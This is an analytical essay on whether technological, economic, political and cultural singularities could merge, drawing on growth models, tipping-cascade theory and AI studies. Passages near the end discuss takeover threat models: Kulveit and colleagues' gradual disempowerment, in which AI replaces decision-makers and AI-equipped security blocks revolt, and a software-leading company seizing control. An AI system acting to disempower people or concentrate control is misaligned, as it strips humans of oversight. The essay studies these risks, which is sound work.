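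Markou's own criticism is that a computed legal order would move discretion to where citizens can't easily challenge it. Somebody would still have to choose which facts the software counts and where the thresholds lie. One of his examples is Robodebt, an Australian scheme that calculated welfare debts automatically. The decisive choice there was to spread a person's yearly income evenly over the year, a method most of the people affected never saw. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and then lost their job would appear to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those when they were rightly claiming benefits.

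Markou concludes that such an order would no longer be law. That conclusion depends on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's theory, which defines law by how legal decisions connect to one another, so a reader who rejects the theory can reject the conclusion. The Robodebt problem remains whether or not people call the system law.

The theory does suggest that the legal singularity would fit poorly with a technological one, because complete law seems to need a fairly stable world and a technological singularity would not provide it. Luhmann distinguished expectations that people revise when events contradict them from expectations that people keep. A weather forecaster who is wrong changes the forecast, but a legislature doesn't repeal the law against theft when someone steals. If technology were changing quickly, a complete set of rules would soon fail to cover new situations. Software could rewrite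 the rules continually, but then people could no longer rely on them, and the equilibrium that Alarie predicts would be gone.

### A break caused by expectation

All these proposals treat politics as responding to technology that already exists, but Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that the response could come first. He defines the social singularity as a break in society caused by the expected approach of a technological singularity, whether or not the technology ever arrives. Protest alone doesn't count, because the reaction has to be strong enough to redirect how people develop, use or govern AI.

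Jedlička starts from the observation that people act on what they believe about a situation. If customers expect a sound bank to fail, they withdraw their money, and the bank can fail as a result. Beliefs about AI could have similar effects once organised groups take them up. Marx's analysis of industrial society influenced that society, because political movements acted on the analysis and other movements formed to oppose them. Jedlička imagines a similar split over AI between people whose income depends on the industry and people who have lost work or autonomy. He sees early signs of resistance in hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage training data and Hollywood writers' campaign for rules on AI. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled, which may make them better at organising than earlier opponents of machines.

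The reaction could then affect the technology in several ways:

- **It could speed it up.** Fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb led the United States to start its own programme, although Germany never came close. The largest cloud companies' spending boom is also partly a bet on AI that doesn't exist yet.
- **It could redirect it.** Early political choices can fix the path of a technology for a long time. The British Parliament settled a dispute over the width of railway tracks in 1846, for example. Jedlička expects the European Union, China and the United States to take AI in different directions because their institutions differ.
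- **It could prevent it.** A forecast of a technological singularity might defeat itself by frightening people into stopping it.

Jedlička also allows that the reaction might fail. A government might suppress a revolt and come out stronger, or people might ignore the warnings and the technological singularity might happen anyway.

He cites a model by the sociologist Mark Granovetter that shows how such a reaction could run away. In one example, 100 people are in a square, and each will join a riot once a certain number of others have joined. One person needs no others, one needs one, one needs two, and so on up to 99. The first person starts, which brings in the second, and this feedback loop continues until all 100 are rioting. But if the person who needed one other rioter needs two instead, the first person riots alone. A survey would find almost no difference between the two crowds, so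 the model also explains why outsiders would fail to predict the outcome.

This is the most useful of the political proposals for judging whether the singularities would merge, because it includes a causal link from politics back to technology. But Jedlička doesn't say how much redirection would count as a social singularity. The United States already restricts exports of advanced chips to China, partly out of concern about future AI. If that is enough, the social singularity has already happened without much of a break in society, but if it takes something on the scale of a revolution, nothing close has happened. The pauses that AI companies announced in 2026 don't settle the matter, since they followed real security incidents as well as fears about the future.

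History also gives more support for speeding up and redirecting than for prevention. Jedlička's examples of resistance include the Luddites, who broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing rioters, who attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. As he acknowledges, their direct effects were often short-lived. He uses them to argue against scenarios, such as Kulveit and colleagues', in which people gradually lose control to AI and put up little resistance. The examples are good evidence that people would resist, but not that they would succeed.

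### The collective brain

The theory of self-reinforcing growth is better developed for culture than for politics. People inherit tools and techniques that no individual could invent alone, and then improve on them, a process anthropologists call cumulative culture. In *Innovation in the collective brain*, Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016) argue that innovation depends less on rare geniuses than on how many people exchange ideas and how well connected they are.

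Joseph Henrich had published a simple model of this in 2004. Everyone in a population of N people tries to copy the most skilled member. Most copies are worse than the original, but they vary, and now and then one is better. The larger the population, the better its best copy is likely to be. The change in average skill per generation is

−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

where α measures how far a typical copy falls short and β measures how much copies vary. If α is seven times β, the two terms balance at a population of about 616. A larger population gains skill from one generation to the next, and a smaller one loses it. Henrich used the model to explain why people in Tasmania seem to have given up bone tools and fishing after rising seas cut the island off from Australia, though archaeologists dispute this account.

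If better skills can feed more people, skill and population each increase the other. This still wouldn't give a singularity, because the change in skill per generation depends on the logarithm of the population, N, so each doubling of N adds only a fixed 0.69β to it. If each unit of skill multiplied the population by a constant factor, which is a generous assumption, skill would grow exponentially and the population faster than exponentially, as in Kurzweil's theory, but both would still be finite at every date.

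Data from Pacific islands suggest a similarly gradual relationship between population and technology. *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (Kline and Boyd, 2010) counted the kinds of fishing tools that ten societies used before or soon after contact with Europeans. Malekula had 1,100 people and 13 kinds of tool, and Hawaii had 275,000 people and 71. Hawaii therefore had 250 times the population but only 5.5 times as many kinds of tool, or about 24% more for each doubling of population. Ten societies are a small sample, and *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (Vaesen and colleagues, 2016) argues that the wider archaeological record doesn't support the link.

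More contact isn't always better either. *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups* (Derex and Boyd, 2016) describes an experiment in which partly connected groups produced more complex solutions than fully connected ones. People who could see everyone's work tended to settle on the same approach, whereas separate subgroups found different ones that they could later combine.

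This matters for AI because a company can run a million copies of one model. Copies that give similar answers add much less variety than a million different people would, and growth in the collective-brain model comes from variety. Counting each copy as a new mind would therefore greatly overstate how much the collective brain grows. If β is zero, a population of any size fails to improve.

### Shorter attention

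Lorenz-Spreen, Mønsted and colleagues (2019) measured the speed of culture directly in *Accelerating dynamics of collective attention*, by studying how quickly topics become popular and fade. A hashtag that reached the top 50 on Twitter stayed there for an average of 17.5 hours in 2013 and 11.9 hours in 2016. Since the list always has 50 places, the number of arrivals must have risen from about 69 a day to about 101. Topics peaked no higher than before, but they rose and faded faster.

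The same pattern appeared in a century of phrases in books, four decades of cinema ticket sales, and several years of Google searches and Reddit comments. Wikipedia articles and scientific papers were exceptions, which suggests that people looking for knowledge behave differently from people following the news.

To explain the pattern, Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues built a model in which topics compete for a fixed amount of attention and people tire of what they have already seen. Raising the speed at which people produce and consume content was enough to reproduce the faster turnover. The results fit the sociologist Hartmut Rosa's theory that social life is accelerating, but they don't show a runaway, because the speed of production is an input to the model. Shorter attention could plausibly lead people to publish more, which would create a feedback loop, but the researchers didn't measure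 this.

It would also be easy to find a singularity in the hashtag figures. A straight line through the two averages reaches zero in 2022, which would count as a singularity by Donoho's rule about the time between events. A steady decline of 12% a year fits the averages equally well and never reaches zero. The straight line was wrong, because hashtags still lasted longer than an instant after 2022.

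Turnover is also a doubtful measure of cultural change, because a football league can put a new hashtag at the top every weekend without changing anyone's beliefs or habits. Wikipedia and science, the exceptions, are the parts of culture closest to technical progress, which makes the findings harder to connect to a technological singularity.

### AI-generated content and sameness

AI could greatly increase the supply of content, which in Lorenz-Spreen's model would shorten attention further. The studies so far provide more evidence about variety than about speed, and in most of them AI reduces variety.

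For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave open-ended requests to more than 70 language models. Models from different companies often produced very similar answers. When 25 of them wrote metaphors about time, nearly all the answers compared time to either a river or a weaver. A person who switches from one chatbot to another may therefore get less variety than they expect.

People who write with AI also start to write more alike. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) asked 118 people in India and the United States to write about their own culture, with or without AI suggestions, in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*. The suggestions made the Indian participants write in a more American style. They also saved the Americans more effort than the Indians, presumably because the Americans had less to correct.

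AI seems to influence speech as well. In *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, Yakura and colleagues analysed transcripts of academic talks and podcasts. They found that words ChatGPT uses unusually often, such as "delve" and "meticulous", abruptly became more common after its release. This is the best evidence that AI can change culture quickly, though a few fashionable words are a small change, and slang has always spread fast.

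Science shows a related narrowing. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao et al., 2026) examined about 41 million papers. Researchers who used AI published more and were cited more, but together they covered a range of topics about 5% smaller. The study goes back decades, so much of the AI in it predates chatbots. The effect is modest, but it matters for the collective brain because the group explored less even though its members benefited individually.

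The game of Go is an exception. Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, studied 5.8 million moves by professional players over seven decades. After an AI program beat a leading professional in 2016, human players made better and more original moves. Go has a clear winner, so players can tell whether an unfamiliar move is good. A novelist given a strange suggestion by a chatbot has no such test, and may prefer a more familiar phrase.

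Culture could run away towards uniformity if AI learns from text that earlier AI wrote. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a series of models, each on the output of the one before. Rare material disappeared first, and later models produced nonsense. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church architecture led to a list of jackrabbits. If a culture in this loop lost 10% of its remaining variety each round, 35% of the original variety would be left after ten rounds and 12% after twenty.

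If fresh human work added new variety equal to 5% of the original amount each round, the total would level off at half its starting value. In experiments for *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) similarly found that models avoided collapse if developers kept the original human data and added the generated text to it. Developers have strong reasons to do this, so a complete collapse seems unlikely. The more realistic risk is that culture settles at a lower level of variety, particularly if people who write with AI contribute less that is new.

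### One centre or many

Unlike a singleton, Borders's order would have no centre of decision at the top. But Bostrom's definition of a singleton is broad enough to include a network without a government. He imagines a moral code that tells its followers to treat one another better than they treat outsiders. Suppose that each person loses 1 unit by following the code and gains 4 units in dealings with a fellow follower. People then benefit from joining once more than a quarter of the population belongs, and the benefit grows as others join. The result would be a single order that nobody runs, but it would hardly satisfy Borders, whose argument depends on people being able to leave.

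Complete law fits better with one centre than with many. A thousand experiments in government would produce a thousand bodies of law, and a company dealing with several of them would face new uncertainty about which applied. A singleton could impose one set of rules, although Bostrom notes it could also allow great diversity within its borders.

Bostrom suggests that a singleton could form if all advanced cultures came to share the same basic values. The AI studies provide little evidence that cultural uniformity would lead to political unity in this way, because they mostly measure vocabulary, style and choice of topic. People who write in the same style can still want incompatible things, and civil wars often divide people who share a language.

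Jedlička expects political systems to diverge, as each reacts to AI through its own institutions. But the expectation of a technological singularity could also bring governments together. Bostrom points out that the League of Nations and the United Nations both grew out of world wars, and he thinks another catastrophe could build support for a stronger world authority. Fear of AI might build that support without a catastrophe if governments saw AI as a common danger. If each government mainly feared that another country would reach the singularity first, the result would be an arms race.

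## How feedback between domains could create one shared singularity

In an arms race over AI, political fear would speed up technological progress, and faster progress would add to the fear. Whether feedback like this could turn several domains into one runaway process depends on how strong it is. The feedback loop between population and technology has the longest historical record.

### Population and technology

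Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, starts from the fact that an invention costs the same however many people use it. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something, twice as many people produce twice as many inventions, and everyone can use all of them. The growth rate of technology, A, is then proportional to population, p:

(dA/dt)/A = gp

Here g measures research productivity per person. The other half of the loop comes from Thomas Malthus. For most of history, better farming didn't make people richer for long, because the population grew until income fell back to subsistence. If land accounts for a third of output, which Kremer considers a generous estimate, technology that is 1% better supports about 3% more people. Population then grows three times as fast as technology in percentage terms:

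dp/dt = 3gp²

This growth is hyperbolic, and it is a joint process as defined in the first section. Technology would grow only exponentially if the population were fixed, and without improving technology the population would stop growing once it reached the number of people the land could feed.

The explosion also occurs under a much weaker assumption about research, that each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage. A constant population would then improve technology only linearly, but in the coupled model dp/dt is proportional to p^(5/3), and the exponent is still above 1.

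Kremer's population figures run from one million BC to 1990. Annual growth was about 0.06% in AD 1, when there were 170 million people; 0.6% in 1800, when there were 900 million; and 2% in 1960, when there were 3 billion. On average, growth was about 0.52 percentage points higher for each extra billion people. The early figures rest on archaeological guesswork, and a good fit to one curve can't show what caused the pattern. Kremer's other test is more informative because it compares societies that had no contact with one another. Those with more land, and so more people to begin with, had faster technological change. But only a handful of regions were isolated long enough to be compared.

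The runaway ended because one of its links changed. People can't multiply arbitrarily fast, so technology eventually outran population and incomes rose. Past a certain income, people have fewer children as they get richer, and better technology then slows population growth instead of speeding it up. By 1980, Kremer's fitted line implied population growth of 2.3% a year, but the actual rate was 1.8%. So a link measured during a runaway may be a poor guide to how the runaway ends. Machines that did research could restore the link, since a richer company can buy more of them.

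### Technology and capital

Johansen and Sornette apply the same idea to technology, A, and capital, K, with the population held fixed. Leaving out constants, their equations are:

dA/dt = A^θ K^β

dK/dt = A^(1−α) K^α

The exponent θ describes how much existing technology helps research, β how much capital helps research, and α how much capital contributes to output. If capital is fixed, technology becomes infinite in finite time only if θ is above 1. Capital can't become infinite in finite time if technology is fixed, because α is below 1.

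To see what happens when both can grow, suppose that both become infinite at the same critical time, t_c:

A ∝ (t_c − t)^(−δ) and K ∝ (t_c − t)^(−κ)

The rate of change of A is then proportional to (t_c − t)^(−δ−1), and similarly for K. Each side of each equation must contain the same power of (t_c − t), so

δ + 1 = θδ + βκ

κ + 1 = (1 − α)δ + ακ

The second condition gives κ = δ − 1/(1 − α). Substituting that into the first gives

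δ = (1 + β − α) / [(1 − α)(θ + β − 1)]

κ = (2 − θ − α) / [(1 − α)(θ + β − 1)]

If θ is at most 1, both exponents are positive exactly when θ + β is greater than 1, so neither θ nor β has to exceed 1 by itself. Roughly, this is because capital grows along with technology, so its contribution to research adds to technology's own.

For example, let α = 1/3, θ = 0.5 and β = 0.7. Then δ is 10.25 and κ is 8.75, so technology grows about 1,200-fold and capital about 430-fold whenever the remaining time halves. If capital starts at 1 and technology at 0.87, the critical time is t = 9.6. If each had grown while the other stayed at its starting value, technology would have reached only about 33 by then, and capital about 18.

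The derivation assumes a shared critical time, and that assumption alone would be a weak basis for saying that the domains converge. But there is also reason to expect a shared time here, because neither capital nor technology can become infinite without the other. Technology would stay finite if capital did, because θ is at most 1, and capital would stay finite if technology did, because α is below 1.

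That guarantee fails if technology's own feedback is strong enough. When θ exceeds 2 − α, or 1.67 in this example, technology becomes infinite so abruptly that capital is still finite at the critical time. Stronger feedback within one domain can therefore make a shared singularity less likely.

Johansen and Sornette then let population grow in proportion to capital, as it would if income per person stayed at subsistence. With L for population and γ for the contribution of researchers, the equations become

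dA/dt = L^(β+γ) A^θ

dL/dt = L A^(1−α)

Matching powers as before gives δ = 1/(1 − α) for technology. For population, it gives

κ = (2 − θ − α) / [(1 − α)(β + γ)]

The published formula for κ lacks the factor (1 − α), which changes the numbers but not the conclusion. With α = 1/3, β + γ = 1 and θ = −2.1 (the value that Bloom and colleagues' estimates imply for the whole US economy), κ is 5.65. The published formula gives 3.8, which doesn't satisfy the equations.

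In this example, the coupled system explodes even at θ = −2.1, where every discovery makes the next one much harder. This is possible because labour, the third variable, grows with output, which removes the minimum value of θ that an explosion would otherwise require. Human labour stopped growing with output when birth rates fell, so the result is relevant today only if machines can replace workers. Even then, it assumes that plentiful capital can make up for whatever is scarce, which is often untrue.

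Johansen and Sornette use the model to explain why their fitted curves for population and the economy both reach a singularity in about 2052. But coupled quantities don't always stop accelerating at the same time. *Human population and atmospheric carbon dioxide growth dynamics* (2014) treats population as arguably the main driver of atmospheric carbon dioxide, yet finds that population stopped accelerating in the mid-1960s, while carbon dioxide kept accelerating until 1990.

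### When one runaway domain drags another

In the two-way models, each domain depends on the other. If the influence runs only one way, the second domain might respond too weakly to follow the first into a singularity.

Let x = 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1, and let a second quantity, y, start at 1. The table compares three ways x might drive y.

| Time | x | y, if dy/dt = √x | y, if dy/dt = x | y, if dy/dt = xy |
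|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 2.8 | 5.6 | 100 |
| 0.999999 | 1,000,000 | 3.0 | 14.8 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 | Infinite | 3 | Infinite | Infinite |

If y grows at a rate equal to the square root of x, it gains only 2 in total by the time x becomes infinite. Its growth rate also becomes infinite at that moment, but too briefly to make y infinite. If y grows at a rate equal to x, it becomes infinite at the same moment as x.

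The middle case shows why relying on infinities can mislead. The equations give both domains a singularity at t = 1, but by the time x has grown a million-fold, y has grown less than 15-fold. No real process reaches infinity, so if x levelled off at a million, the second domain would have changed far less than the first. The two stay together only in the last column, where x sets the percentage growth rate of y.

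Suppose x is the quality of AI software and y is the output of the construction industry. Better software might help builders plan, order and schedule, but concrete would still need time to set, so construction would resemble the square-root case more than the last column. A software company's output might come close to the last column.

### How a break spreads

These equations suit quantities that can grow without limit. Politics and culture have few such quantities, so an abrupt change there is easier to describe as a tipping point, where a system moves from one stable state to another. Climate scientists and ecologists have studied how one tipping point can set off the next.

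Klose, Wunderling and colleagues (2021), in *What do we mean, 'tipping cascade'?*, use two idealised systems, each with a normal state near −1 and an alternative state near +1. The second one follows

dx₂/dt = −x₂³ + x₂ + c₂ + ½d(x₁ + 1)

Here c₂ is the outside pressure on the second system, and d is the strength of the link from the first. Without the link, the second system tips once c₂ passes about 0.385. While the first system is in its normal state, x₁ is about −1 and the last term adds almost nothing. If d is 0.2, the first system adds about 0.215 to the pressure on the second when it tips. Whether the second system then tips too depends on how much pressure it was already under. The figures below ignore any effect of the second system on the first.

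| Outside pressure on the second system | Total after the first system tips | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.365 | **Two-phase cascade:** the second system holds and tips only if pressure on the first keeps rising |
| 0.20 | 0.415 | **Domino cascade:** the first system's tipping is enough to tip the second |
| 0.34 | 0.555 | **Joint cascade:** the second system starts to tip almost as soon as the first does |

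In the two-phase example, pressure on the first system would have to rise from 0.385 to about 1.1 before the second tipped, so there is time to stop the cascade. By contrast, Klose and colleagues find that a domino cascade can hardly be stopped once it has begun. A system close to tipping normally gives warning by recovering more and more slowly from small disturbances, but in a domino cascade only the first system does this. A political system might therefore look as stable as before until the economy had already tipped.

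Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues (2024), in *Global polycrisis*, classify crises by cause instead of timing. They identify three ways for crises in several global systems to become synchronised:

- **Domino effects**, in which one system's crisis triggers another's. This is the case where one domain drives the rest.
- **Feedbacks between systems**, which correspond to a joint process.
- **Common stresses**, which act on several systems at once. For example, cheap AI could unsettle both the labour market and the media without either affecting the other.

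Common stress is an intermediate case between coincidence and one system driving another. The breaks have a shared cause, but preventing one wouldn't prevent the other. Common stress also makes joint cascades hard to interpret, because two systems that tip together may be reacting to the same pressure rather than to each other. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) notes that random shocks which hit separate systems in the same way can turn a domino cascade into a joint one. None of these patterns implies a single centre of decision afterwards, since several governments could fall together and leave more rivals than before.

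Klose and colleagues assume that both systems tip equally fast and that pressure rises slowly, and neither assumption fits AI and politics well. The 2026 paper adds that the existing mathematics mostly covers systems that each have only two stable states, and often only two or three such systems linked in one direction. Science, the economy, politics and culture would make at least four systems, with links in both directions. The theory helps tell the patterns apart, but it can't predict which one would occur.

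### Software, chips and factories

In 2025, researchers at Forethought, an Oxford institute that studies the effects of AI, distinguished three possible explosions, which differ in how much of the economy takes part. In a software explosion, AI improves AI programs on existing chips. In the second kind, AI also designs better chips. In a full industrial explosion, AI and robots also build chips, factories, power stations and more robots.

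Each added feedback loop can make up for weakness in the others. Suppose that doubling cumulative research improves software by 0.8 doublings, so r is 0.8. In the earlier model, software progress would slow down, with each doubling taking about 19% longer than the last. Now suppose the same research also improves chips by 0.5 doublings. Research capacity depends on software multiplied by hardware, so it rises by 1.3 doublings, which is above the threshold of 1. Each doubling of capacity would then take about 15% less time than the last.

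The example leaves out manufacturing. Unlike new software, a better chip design is no use for research until a factory has made the chips, and a new factory takes years to build. The widest loop is therefore the slowest as well as the strongest. A software explosion might end before the first improved factory opened, and the technological and economic breaks would then come years apart.

There are few estimates of how far the software loop would go by itself. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, Tom Davidson of Forethought estimated in March 2025 that it would most likely compress three years of AI progress into one year, and might compress as many as ten. Whether that would be enough to start the chip and factory loops would depend on what AI could do by then.

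An explosion in technology could also affect politics by leaving less time for decisions. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a few years, and that hard-to-reverse decisions would then arrive in rapid succession. Its examples include new weapons of mass destruction, autocracy that relies on AI, and races for resources in space. If a century of progress took five years, events would come 20 times as fast, and a law that a parliament would normally debate for two years would need a decision in about five weeks. Technology would then overwhelm political institutions without making them faster. That could still be a regime change, because decisions would fall to the people who could act within five weeks.

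The three explosions would probably favour different distributions of power. One company could run a software explosion in its own data centres. An industrial explosion needs mines, machine tools, electricity and land, which no single company or country controls. So an industrial explosion, which would join the most domains, might begin with more centres of power than a software explosion, which is the narrowest of the three. However, a company far ahead in software could use its lead to take control of the rest.

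### Revenue, investment and computing power

A weaker version of the industrial loop is already running. AI companies sell access to their models, and the sales attract investment, which buys computing power for better models. Each step now involves large sums of money.

OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News. The Business Times put it above $40 billion in August 2026, and Axios, citing unnamed sources, put annual recurring revenue near $70 billion at the end of September. A rise of that size in under seven weeks is hard to believe, so the last two figures may measure different things. Reuters, also citing an unnamed source, reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July.

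Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on capital projects in 2026, 77% more than the year before. Much of the industry's spending goes to chipmakers. Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to 26 July was $96.2 billion, more than double that of a year earlier, and $89 billion of it came from data centres, according to Fortune.

OpenAI and Anthropic together have revenues of $105 billion to $135 billion a year. If they spent all of it on computing power, it would cover only 14% to 19% of what the four giants plan to spend. The giants' spending could still be profitable, because chips earn money for several years and the giants have AI revenue of their own. But most of the money seems to come from outside the loop, from investors and from businesses such as advertising and online shopping. Without those sources, the loop would have a much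 smaller budget.

Expectations therefore play a large part. Reuters reported in September 2026, citing Bloomberg, that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. A higher valuation makes it cheaper to raise money for chips, and new chips give investors a reason to value the company more highly. Investors' expectations can sustain this loop for some time before customers' spending has to justify the valuation.

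Ide and Sornette's *Oscillatory Finite-Time Singularities in Finance, Population and Rupture* describes a stock market model with a similar loop and an opposing force. Some investors buy because the price has risen, and respond more than proportionally to large rises. Others sell when the price is far above what they think the asset is worth. Together, the two forces can produce ever faster swings that end in a finite-time singularity, so a correcting force doesn't necessarily prevent a runaway. In a real market, the singularity would presumably be a crash or some other change of regime.

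The AI loop is still small, with revenue of $135 billion, or a little over 0.1% of world output. If that revenue tripled every year, close to OpenAI's pace between 2024 and 2025, it would reach a tenth of today's world output in about four years. Soon afterwards, either AI revenue growth would have to slow or the whole economy would have to grow explosively. On present evidence a slowdown looks more likely, because the share of companies that report any effect of AI on profits has stayed flat, and customers won't keep tripling their spending without a return.

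### The economy, culture and the state

Domains could also converge on a loss of human control, even if nothing grew explosively. Jan Kulveit and colleagues described such a process in 2025 and called it "gradual disempowerment". In Jedlička's summary, AI first becomes better than human experts in many connected areas. In the economy, it replaces workers and then decision-makers. In culture, AI-generated content changes which ideas spread and may exploit human weaknesses. The state becomes an efficient bureaucracy run by AI, in which citizens have little say. Institutions slowly stop serving human interests, and the change is effectively irreversible.

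The three losses could plausibly reinforce one another. A government that taxed machines instead of wages would have less reason to keep workers content. If it neglected them, they would have less money to support newspapers or political parties, and weaker parties would make it easier for companies to replace more workers.

Losses of influence that would die out with two domains can grow with three. Suppose that whenever people lose 1 point of influence in one domain, they lose 0.6 points in each of the others the following year. With two domains, a loss of 1 point in both leads to further losses of 0.6 and then 0.36, which shrink towards zero. With three, each domain is affected by the other two, so a loss of 1 point in each leads to further losses of 1.2 and then 1.44. The losses keep growing until there is little influence left to lose, even though no link between domains is stronger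 than before.

Jedlička objects that the scenario includes only feedback that makes matters worse and omits the resistance he expects, which would counteract it. He also doubts that disempowerment would be "global and permanent", as Kulveit and colleagues put it, because he expects countries to take AI in different directions.

The calculation can include Jedlička's objection. If people win back 0.3 points in each domain for every point they lost there the year before, each year's loss is 0.9 times the last, and the losses die out. If they win back only 0.1 points, the multiplier is 1.1 and the losses still grow. So resistance alone doesn't refute the scenario. Jedlička doesn't estimate how strong the resistance would be, and Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, as he describes it, doesn't include an estimate of the links between domains either.

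Jedlička's claim that the scenario contains no restraining feedback is also too strong. He acknowledges elsewhere that Kulveit and colleagues discuss ways for governments to intervene, and these could restrain the process if governments used them. They also partly answer him on revolt, since they assume that a security apparatus equipped with AI would prevent a potential revolution. Jedlička thinks they treat conflict too briefly, and he seems right. But their assumption exposes a weakness in his historical examples. Strikers in the nineteenth century had power because employers needed them. Workers replaced by AI would not have that power, and AI soldiers might never refuse orders the way Soviet troops did in 1991.

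Resistance would therefore probably work best early, while employers and governments still depend on people, but that is also when the losses are smallest and fewest people have a reason to resist. People might avoid this problem if expectations moved them to act before the losses arrived, as in Jedlička's social singularity. They would then be acting on a forecast that the companies and investors who profit from AI would have a strong incentive to dispute.

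## Bottlenecks and brakes that keep domains apart

Economists know of a brake that, unlike organised resistance, works without anyone intending it. When one part of an economy becomes much more productive, the parts that haven't improved take up a larger share of spending and labour, and they eventually limit how fast the whole economy grows.

### Baumol's cost disease

In the 1960s, the economist William Baumol noticed that four musicians took as long to play a string quartet in 1965 as in 1865 but earned far more, according to ArtsJournal's *Economist William Baumol*. Rising productivity had pushed up wages in factories and offices, so concert halls had to pay musicians more or lose them. Concerts therefore became more expensive relative to manufactured goods. Baumol turned this "cost disease" into a general model in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (1967).

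Suppose an economy has 100 workers, each of whom makes one unit of goods or one unit of services, and people always want equal amounts of both. Half the workers do each job, and the economy produces 50 units of each. If workers who make goods become ten times as productive, about nine of them can make all the goods while the other 91 provide services. The economy then produces about 91 units of each, 82% more than before. Even if factories became infinitely productive and freed all 100 workers for services, output would only double from its original level.

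In this example, services go from half of all spending to 91%. *Baumol's Cost Disease in Times of Rising Income Inequality* (2022) reports strong evidence that the relative price of services keeps rising. Baumol didn't expect this to ruin anyone, because a growing economy can afford to spend an ever larger share of its income on health care and education. People in the example get 82% more of both goods and services.

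Aghion and colleagues apply the same idea to AI, and suggest that growth may depend more on what is essential and hard to improve than on what people do well. Runaway growth in one industry would then shrink that industry's share of the economy, and might barely affect total output.

### How easily one input can replace another

The example assumes that nobody accepts extra goods in place of services. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. A standard formula for two equally weighted inputs, x and y, is

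total = (½x^ρ + ½y^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

The table keeps x at 1 while y grows.

| y | Total if σ = 0.5 | Total if σ = 1 | Total if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.00 | 1,000 | 250,500 |

If σ is 0.5, the total never exceeds 2, the same limit as in the example with 100 workers. If σ is 2, the total grows without limit as y grows, even if x is zero.

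The coupled model of technology, A, and capital, K, from the previous section assumes that σ is 1. Its singularity depends on that assumption. A version for any other elasticity replaces the equation for capital with

dK/dt = (αK^ρ + (1 − α)A^ρ)^(1/ρ)

If σ is below 1, ρ is negative. The term with A then shrinks towards zero as technology improves, but it never becomes negative, so the sum in brackets is always at least αK^ρ. Because the outer power, 1/ρ, is also negative, a larger sum gives a smaller result. It follows that

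dK/dt ≤ α^(1/ρ)K

Capital therefore grows at most exponentially, however good technology becomes, so it is finite at every date. Up to any given date, K^β stays below some finite number M, and dA/dt is at most M times A^θ. With θ no greater than 1, technology also stays finite, so the model no longer has a finite-time singularity.

Growth could still be fast. Suppose capital receives a third of income, each $3 of capital yields $1 of output a year, and people save a quarter of output. At an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited technology would at most triple the output from a given stock of capital. The capital stock could then grow by up to 25% a year before wear and tear. At an elasticity of 0.3, the limit on its growth would be about 13% a year.

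Technology and capital would also grow at different rates. With the earlier values of θ = 0.5 and β = 0.7, technology's percentage growth rate would eventually be 1.4 times capital's, so technology would grow about 16,000-fold while capital grew 1,000-fold.

The proof assumes that better technology makes workers more productive but doesn't improve the machines, a gap that matters for AI. If each machine also kept getting better, the limit on dK/dt would rise over time, and a singularity would again be possible.

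Politics can be a bottleneck, but that has to be shown case by case, because politics and culture are only analogous to economic inputs with a low elasticity of substitution. A data centre needs planning permission, and no number of chips can replace it. But the formula requires a quantity of each input, and nobody can say what twice as much politics would be. A parliament can also remove a legal obstacle with one vote, using almost no resources, whereas fixing a shortage of nurses takes years of training. And politics can stop production outright for reasons unrelated to scarcity.

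### Weak links in the whole economy

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) apply this reasoning to the US economy. They divide production into tasks that are all essential and set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3. People or machines can do each task, and firms switch to machines once machines are cheaper.

Their evidence for a low elasticity includes the history of computing. The share of business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though computing power grew enormously. Prices fell faster than use grew, as one would expect if extra computing is a poor substitute for everything else. The recent boom in data centres could raise the share again, but that wouldn't refute them, because in their model computers earn a larger share when they take over new tasks.

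Software accounts for about 2% of the US economy. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3, making software infinitely productive would raise output by less than 1%. Doing the same for cognitive work that accounts for a third of the economy would raise output by just under a fifth. These calculations hold the set of automated tasks fixed, but most past growth came from automating more tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did about a third of tasks in American business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Without that increase, at least 87% of productivity growth after 1950 would not have happened.

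Those estimates rest on what they call a "heroic measurement". They asked an AI research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge when machines took them over. If the tool's rate of automation is right, machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. If automation went only half as fast, that minimum falls to 0.1 points, and much of the argument about the past loses its support.

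In two simulations, automation produces new ideas, which lead to more automation. In the slower one, machines everywhere keep improving at the average rate for American business. Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than if growth had stayed at 2%. The outcome in the very long run depends on the last few tasks left to automate.

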